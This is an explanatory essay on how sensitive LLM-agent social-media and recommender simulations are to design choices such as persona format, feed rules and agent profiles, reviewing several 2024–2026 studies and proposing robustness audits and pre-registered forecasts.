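A result can also depend on whether researchers compare separate runs or track one run over time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a new version of their shopping simulation with 1,021 Amazon customers and added 366 users of the music service Last.fm. When they compared runs at the end, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to consume more varied items. But each person's variety fell over the course of a single run, whichever recommender they used. The researchers call the apparent gain illusory.

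Both results can be true. Suppose the number of equally common categories per person falls from 10 to 8 when people rarely follow recommendations, and from 12 to 10 when they often do. The people who often follow recommendations end with two more categories than the others, even though both groups lose two.

Comparing runs shows the effect of following the recommender better than the fall over time does, because only the rate of following differs between runs. The fall over time may have other causes. When simulated users ignore the recommender, they choose mostly from popular items and their own past favourites, which could narrow their consumption anyway. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the rate of following recommendations mainly affected the level of variety and not its long-term course, which fits this explanation, so "illusory" seems too strong.

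Some changes of formula make almost no difference. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) combines variety within users and variety between users into a single score for homogeneity:

1 / √(between² + within²).

An alternative definition gave nearly identical results for seven algorithms, with a correlation of 0.9999. This supports the choice of formula, but not the decision to combine variety between users and variety within users in one score. If variety between users is 3 and variety within users is 4, the score is 0.2. Swapping the two figures leaves the score at 0.2, even though each user now has a narrower range and users differ more from one another, which is what critics of filter bubbles fear.

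### The same persona in another format

Simulations with language-model agents require further design choices, because all the information an agent is given about itself is text. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much the form of that text matters. They began with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no recommender but has outcomes that are easy to measure. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

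Ye and colleagues gave each agent a persona, a short description of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times with two identical agents. Agents based on GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0 per cent when it was a list. The plausible range for the drop is 62 to 88 percentage points.

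| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", but the list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", which may sound more like an order. This difference in wording cannot fully explain the result for GPT-5.2, because the table contains the same instruction as the list and hardly changed how often the model cooperated. A researcher who had tried only the paragraph and the table would have concluded that format does not matter for this model.

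Nor would testing agents one at a time have revealed the problem. Ye and colleagues also had each agent play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. They compared the average size of the effect against these opponents with its size when two agents met:

gap = effect between two agents − average effect against fixed opponents.

For GPT-5.2, changing the paragraph to a list shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points against the fixed opponents and 75 points between agents. Interaction magnified the effect, possibly because one defection provokes another. Changing the paragraph to a table shifted cooperation by 59 points against the fixed opponents but only 1 point between agents.

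*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, reports a result that helps explain this. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2 points a round more than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the agents with the table must have defected almost every time and those with the paragraph almost never. Yet when two agents with the table played each other, they cooperated in about 97 per cent of rounds. An agent's behaviour on its own can therefore be a poor guide to how a population of such agents will behave.

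### Which details change an echo chamber

The second test is closer to social media. In each run, 100 agents discussed the regulation of AI for 15 rounds on a fixed network. Each agent held a fixed position between −2 (strongly opposed) and 2 (strongly in favour). Active agents saw their neighbours' recent posts and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Because positions could not change, the test can show who interacts with whom but not whether agents change their minds.

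The researchers sorted agents into groups by position and used two measures. The first is the share of reposts and replies that stay within a group. The second, stance assortativity, adjusts this share for what chance would produce:

r = (observed share within groups − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

The expected share depends on how much interaction each group sends and receives. With two equally active groups it is 50 per cent, so if 60 per cent of interactions stay within a group, r is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. An r of 0 means agents mix as if at random, and an r of 1 means they interact only with their own group.

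The table gives the change in r for each change of design.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of bullets | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |
| Chance of being active in a round: 50% instead of 30% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
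| Feed of up to ten posts instead of five | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |

GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of cases whether their persona was written in bullet points or in prose, but they directed it at the same agent in only 55 per cent. The share of their interactions that went to other groups was about 5 percentage points higher with the prose persona. Again, the two versions differ in more than layout, because the bulleted one gives the agent's position as a number with a key and the prose one puts it into words.

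The result for DeepSeek depends on the measure. With the prose persona, the share of interactions within groups rose by 7.2 percentage points, which looks like a stronger echo chamber, but r did not change significantly. The share can rise without a change in r when attention shifts towards one group. Suppose one of two groups goes from sending and receiving 50 per cent of all interactions to 70 per cent. The share within groups expected by chance rises from 0.5 to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the observed share rises from 60 to 66.4 per cent, r is still 0.2, so the agents favour their own group no more than before.

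Feed size hardly mattered for any model, but this is weak evidence about recommenders because the feed showed recent posts from neighbours without personalisation. The larger limit may also have barely changed what most agents saw. An agent had about eight neighbours on average, and each was active in 30 per cent of rounds. If the feed reached back two rounds, as the design suggests, an average agent had at most 8 × 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 posts to see, so a limit of five covered nearly all of them.

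The team's earlier paper also reached a different conclusion about feed size. In those runs, a larger feed raised r for GPT-5.2 from 0.247 to 0.277, a statistically significant increase, while the chance of being active had no significant effect. In the later paper, the chance of being active had a significant effect and feed size did not. The later paper uses stricter statistical tests, but these cannot explain why the estimated effect of feed size fell from 0.030 to 0.001. A single round of robustness checks may therefore not be enough to show which details matter.

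### Is every model sensitive to something?

Ye and colleagues accept that all research methods are sensitive to design choices. Surveys depend on the wording of questions, and rule-based simulations depend on their settings. Jiang and colleagues' model, for instance, gives opposite results depending on whether a click raises or lowers interest. But Ye and colleagues point out that other fields have developed ways to deal with this sensitivity. Social scientists, for example, sometimes run every reasonable version of an analysis and report the full range of results.

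The reply works best for settings that correspond to something in the world. For example, researchers can, at least in principle, measure whether a click raises people's interest and set the simulation to match. The reply works less well for a choice such as describing people to a language model in a bulleted list, because no fact about people can show whether that format is correct.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows why it is difficult to choose the format whose results best match human data. Cummins had language models answer two psychological questionnaires in place of 85 real people. He made 252 versions by combining nine models and their settings with three amounts of personal information and three ways of presenting the questions. He checked whether each version ranked the people correctly, reproduced the spread of answers and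 recovered the relationship between the two questionnaires. Versions that did well on one test often did badly on another. When he reran a published study in 66 ways, the correlation between simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

The choice of model matters in more practical tests too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept an AI shop assistant the same and changed only the language model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the customer. A company that compared two assistants using different simulated customers could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the assistant.

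### What an audit involves

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS to help researchers find the choices they should test. Eight of its categories concern the design of the simulation, such as the language model, the agents' memory, the network and the population size. Five concern how that same design is presented to the agents as text, including format, wording and the order of instructions.

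The audit starts with a precise claim and a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether a changed simulation still supports it. Researchers then identify which of the details they plan to vary correspond to something in the world being modelled. If the result depends on a detail that exists in that world, such as how connected like-minded people are at the start, the claim holds only under certain conditions. If the result depends on a detail with no such counterpart, such as the use of bullet points, it is partly a product of the software. Researchers can conclude that the claim is robust, limited in scope or sensitive to implementation, or that the audit is inconclusive.

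In the tests with GPT-5.2, the claim that agents reliably cooperate was classed as sensitive to implementation. The claim that an echo chamber forms was inconclusive in the later paper because the researchers had not set a threshold for what counts as one. The earlier paper had set the threshold at half of all interactions being within groups. It classed the claim as limited in scope because the network with the fewest initial links between like-minded agents reached only 46 per cent. But r in that network was 0.142, so its agents already favoured their own group more than chance would produce. The verdict therefore depends on the measure, and TRAILS leaves measurement out as a separate stage of the work.

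Deciding which simulation settings correspond to something in the real world also takes judgement. Ye and colleagues class feed size and the chance of being active as implementation details, but people differ in how much they scroll and how often they log in, so both would be worth reporting as conditions in a study of recommenders.

Stronger claims need more checking. The first two columns of the table below follow the three levels that Ye and colleagues set out. The last column adds lessons from the Princeton replication and the need for a comparison run.

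| Kind of claim | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: something can happen | Feeds can narrow among simulated users | Several random seeds, more than one wording and more than one language model |
| Mechanism: one thing causes another | Retraining on users' clicks narrows their feeds | The same, plus changes to profiles, memory, rules of interaction and measures, and a run with the supposed cause removed |
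| Policy: a change would work | Adding random items would broaden feeds on a real app | The same over wider ranges, plus a comparison with how real people respond |

The last check is essential because a result can hold under every prompt and model and still be wrong, if the agents behave in the same unrealistic way each time.

The number of runs required is a serious objection to testing many designs. With just two options in each of the 13 TRAILS categories, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, or about 246,000 runs at 30 per combination. Changing one category at a time takes 14 versions and 420 runs, but it misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a persona format that matters for one language model but not another. Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, trying a wide range of options for each, and using several model families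 before generalizing about language-model agents.

Yang and colleagues compared four recommenders in a simulated shop called RecLoop. They could do a short audit of the comparison by repeating each run with different random seeds, replacing the language model, and removing the instruction that tells agents to stay consistent with their earlier choices. If the four recommenders ranked in the same order on both within-user and between-user measures, the comparison would be much more convincing, even if the amount of narrowing changed every time.

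## Can a simulation predict what a platform change will do?

Platforms usually test a change on some of their users in a randomised trial, called an A/B test. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, object that this can harm real people before anyone has measured the harm. They propose testing changes on simulated users of X and Weibo first, and using a learning program to search for the policy with the best simulated results. Such a search makes errors in the simulated users more serious, because it can settle on a policy that works only on them.

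### Six remedies on one simulated platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested six proposals for making social media less divisive on a simulated platform with 500 agents run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent has a profile based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running US election survey. A run lasts 10,000 steps, and one randomly chosen agent acts at each step, so each agent acts about 20 times on average. The chosen agent sees ten posts and can repost one or write a post about a news headline. After reposting, it can follow that post's author. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version of the platform five times.

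They measured partisan clustering with the E–I index,

(E − I) / (E + I),

where E is the number of follows between political groups and I the number within them. The index is −1 if agents follow only their own side and 1 if they follow only the other. Two groups of equal size that mix at random score about 0. The unmodified platform averaged −0.84, which means that about 8 per cent of follows crossed party lines.

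For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which compares every pair of accounts:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*).

Here xᵢ is the number of followers of account *i*, *n* is the number of accounts and *m* is the average number of followers. If four accounts have two followers each, G is 0. If one account has all eight followers, G is 48/64 = 0.75, the maximum for four accounts. On the unmodified platform, G was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. Agents that were more partisan also had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

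| Version | What changes | Followers of the top agent | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Nothing | 203 | |
| Chronological | Newest posts replace much-reposted ones | 56 | Much less inequality, no less clustering |
| Downplay dominant | Rarely reposted posts get priority | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Boost other party | Posts from political opponents get priority | 188 | Little change |
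| Bridging | Posts that score high on empathy and reasoning get priority | 168 | Slightly less clustering, slightly more inequality |
| Hide statistics | Agents do not see follower and repost counts | 190 | More follows and reposts |
| Hide biographies | Agents do not see a short description of an author before following | 192 | Little change |

Chronological order had the largest effect, cutting the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. The average agent still had 6.9 followers, so agents followed about as many accounts as before but spread their follows more evenly. However, the more partisan agents gained a larger advantage in attention. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral.

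Bridging raised the share of follows that cross party lines only from 8 to 13 per cent (the E–I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74). One of the five runs of the unmodified platform also reached −0.74. An average over five runs is less likely than a single run to reach that level by chance, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

The researchers made each remedy more extreme than a company plausibly would, so they treat the simulated effects as upper bounds on real ones. These bounds hold only if people respond no more strongly than the simulated agents do. If the agents are more rigidly partisan than people, a remedy that fails in the simulation could still work on a real platform.

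### The unmodified platform had an algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". The unmodified platform did have an algorithm, which filled half of each timeline. Five of the ten posts came from accounts the agent followed. The program chose the other five from accounts the agent did not follow, favouring posts with many reposts.

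The chronological version tests the claim better because its five extra posts were simply the newest. Clustering was no weaker in that version, so it did not require ranking by engagement. But inequality fell sharply, which suggests that the ranking had caused much of it. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for clustering but misleading for inequality.

Neither version tests for a filter bubble. The program chose the extra posts by popularity or date, not by an agent's interests, so the experiment cannot show what personalisation would have added.

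### Agents who are told their party

The clustering may come more from how the researchers described the agents than from the platform. A typical profile includes statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of what the agent loves and hates. The lists are based on the survey's feeling thermometers, where a rating of 90 or more becomes "love" and one of 10 or less becomes "hate".

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tested this by removing political statements from the agents' profiles one layer at a time while keeping the platform fixed. It first removed each agent's loves and hates, then its party, then its 2020 vote. Agents always kept their ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they considered important.

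With full profiles, agents formed almost no ties across party lines. Removing the loves and hates hardly changed this. Removing the party as well produced the largest increase in such ties and moved the network towards integration. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies, which other agents read, had little effect. The clustering therefore depended mainly on what each agent was told about itself.

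Some of this is unsurprising, since agents that aren't told their party cannot easily sort by it. Real people do know their party, and Michailidis and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which shared partisanship made people much more likely to form ties. It is therefore realistic that the agents prefer their own side, but the strength of that preference is harder to defend. Among US legislators on Twitter, 21.5 per cent of connections crossed party lines, equivalent to an E–I index of −0.57. Legislators are not typical users, but one might expect them to be more partisan than most.

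No version of the profiles matched all the human data. With full profiles, agents' feelings about the two parties were too polarised by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the loves and hates from the profiles brought these feelings into line with the survey but left the network segregated. Removing enough statements to make the network resemble real ones made the agents' feelings less polarised than those of the people they represented.

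The reason may be that a survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them. Someone who gives the other party a rating of 5 may rarely think about politics, whereas an agent with the same answer in its profile reads it before every decision. To explore this, the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. This did not weaken political clustering, but agents increasingly sorted themselves by their attitude to soccer as their profiles contained fewer political statements. They seem to sort by whatever the profile mentions, which is not how people usually decide whom to follow on a political network.

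Törnberg co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped build the original simulation. The 2025 paper had already called its findings a starting point and said it aimed to identify general mechanisms, not to match real data closely. It also reported the same broad patterns with two other language models. That is a limited defence, because changing the model does not show what would happen with different profiles.

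The comparison between remedies is sounder than the explanation of the clustering, because every remedy was tested on the same kind of agents. But starting with agents who are almost completely segregated may limit how much any remedy can change. Retesting the six remedies with several kinds of profile would show whether they still rank in the same order.

A network can also look realistic as a whole but misrepresent the individuals in it. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose friends for 100 agents modelled on survey respondents. The respondents had rated from 1 to 5 how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. Three models separated the parties more than the respondents reported, one of them by over a point in places. The other two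 models' main error was giving agents, including Republicans, too few Republican friends.

Even when two networks from the same model had nearly equal overall political sorting, the same person could have a different mix of Democrats and Republicans among their contacts in each. Matching a real platform's E–I index would therefore not show that a simulation's agents had realistic contacts. The survey is an imperfect standard because people do not choose their relatives, who may make their reported contacts more politically mixed than the friends they would pick.

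### Few experiments measure the same thing

A direct check would compare a remedy's effect on agents with its effect on people, using the same outcome. The large field experiments do not allow this comparison for the six remedies. The experiments at Meta mainly measured what people saw, did and thought, not how partisan the whole network of follows was. The experiment on X recorded whether people followed certain kinds of account, which is not enough to calculate an E–I index or a Gini coefficient.

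The results from Meta's chronological feed do not confirm the simulation's, because the two measured different outcomes. Meta's feed did not reduce polarisation, measured by feelings towards the other party, while the simulated feed did not reduce clustering in who follows whom. To test the simulated drop in inequality, a platform would have to switch whole communities to the new feed, since users who kept the old one would still affect which accounts become popular.

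Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, came closer to a comparison with people. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets for 20 steps and tested ways to get them to engage with news. One was to replace two or four posts in each feed with news. The researchers compared the results with the YouTube trial by Yu and colleagues, in which hidden news videos had led YouTube to recommend more news. Because the trial changed people's feeds more, they divided each effect by the change in the feed:

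| | Increase in news as a share of the feed | Increase in news as a share of activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, two posts replaced | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts replaced | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| YouTube users | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

Li and colleagues describe the ratios as closely aligned. However, an agent that picked posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news would make up the same share of its activity as of its feed. The agents' ratio with four news posts is closer to 1 than to the human ratio. The ratio also fell as the agents received more news. Going from two news posts to four raised the share of news in the feed by 4.93 percentage points and its share of activity by 4.43. If that rate continued, a change as large as YouTube's would have an effect of about 12.9 points, a fifth less than among people.

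The two studies also defined activity differently, as liking, commenting, reposting or following for the agents and as watching videos for the people. The comparison supports the prediction that more news in a feed leads to more engagement with news, but it provides little evidence about whether the simulation correctly predicts the size of the increase.

The simulation's most striking result has not been compared with human behaviour. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced 1.6 news actions per step, compared with 0.2 when two news posts appeared in random positions. But agents in the control group directed 70 per cent of their actions at the first three posts, whatever those were about. Li and colleagues warn that people scroll through a feed, while a language model reads it as one long text and may favour the beginning for different reasons. In the simulated music market,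 however, most models hardly favoured the top of a list when it showed no popularity counts. The effect of moving a post up may therefore depend heavily on how researchers present the list.

### A forecast made in advance

Researchers who already know the human result can unintentionally choose the settings or the comparison that fits it best. Li and colleagues say a strong test would be to publish a simulation's predictions before running the human experiment. No simulation of a recommender appears to have been tested this way yet, but their own paper contains a prediction that could be. Agents' engagement rose from 0.23 to 0.35 actions per step when news posts appeared under a celebrity's name instead of the news outlet's, and they know of no comparable study of people.

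Facebook's new topic controls, which Meta announced on 13 October 2026, would make a good test on a real platform. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. The recommender researcher Christoph Trattner (2026) notes in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Facebook combines these instructions with the signals it already uses.

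It would be a poor choice to forecast that the feed will show less of a topic after a user removes it, since the control exists to do this. The effect on the variety of the whole feed is harder to guess. Suppose a feed has four equally common topics and the user removes one. If the other three fill the gap, the equivalent number of topics falls to 3. If two new topics share the gap, it rises to about 4.8. People might also use the controls mainly to ask for more of what they already like.

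The launch has already happened, but researchers could still forecast the result of a trial that invites a random half of a group of users to try the controls. Before the trial starts, they would need to publish the code, the language model's version, the outcome they will measure and a range for the expected effect. The range should cover the results from several reasonable ways of writing the agents' profiles.

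The comparison should be between everyone invited and everyone not invited, because people who choose to use the controls may differ from those who don't. If 30 per cent of the invited group and 10 per cent of the other group use them, the invitation has added 20 percentage points. If average entropy is 0.02 lower in the invited group, the effect on those who used the controls because of the invitation is

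0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10,

assuming that the invitation affects feeds only by getting people to use the controls.

A simulation would need accurate estimates of how many people use the controls, what they ask for, and how much weight Facebook gives an instruction when later behaviour contradicts it. These are difficult to get. Language-model agents tend to be more cooperative than people, so they may use the controls too often, but a small pilot could measure the real rate. To see why the weighting matters, suppose removing a topic lowers its score by 3 and each later click on it adds 0.5. Six clicks would then cancel the instruction, but if each click added 0.1, it would take 30. Outsiders do not know these numbers and would have to publish forecasts for a range of them. Meta, however, could connect simulated users to its actual recommender.

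Because of this conflict, the trial should measure feeds more than once. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns before the user has agreed to it, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. He adds that these tests would not show whether the controls reduce polarisation. A forecast about opinions would need a separate survey.

A forecast also has to do better than a simple guess. One way to score it is

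skill = 1 − (error of the simulation / error of the guess).

Suppose the simulation predicts that variety will fall by 10 per cent, and variety actually falls by 4 per cent. The simulation gets the direction right but is off by 6 percentage points, while a prediction of no change is off by only 4. The simulation's skill is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, which means it did worse than the prediction of no change. Researchers could also compare the simulation with forecasts by people who work on recommenders, who may do as well at a lower cost.

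One correct forecast of whether a platform change will raise or lower an outcome would not prove much, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Five correct forecasts in a row would happen by luck only once in 32 attempts, provided that the changes were unrelated and the researchers published every forecast, including the failures.
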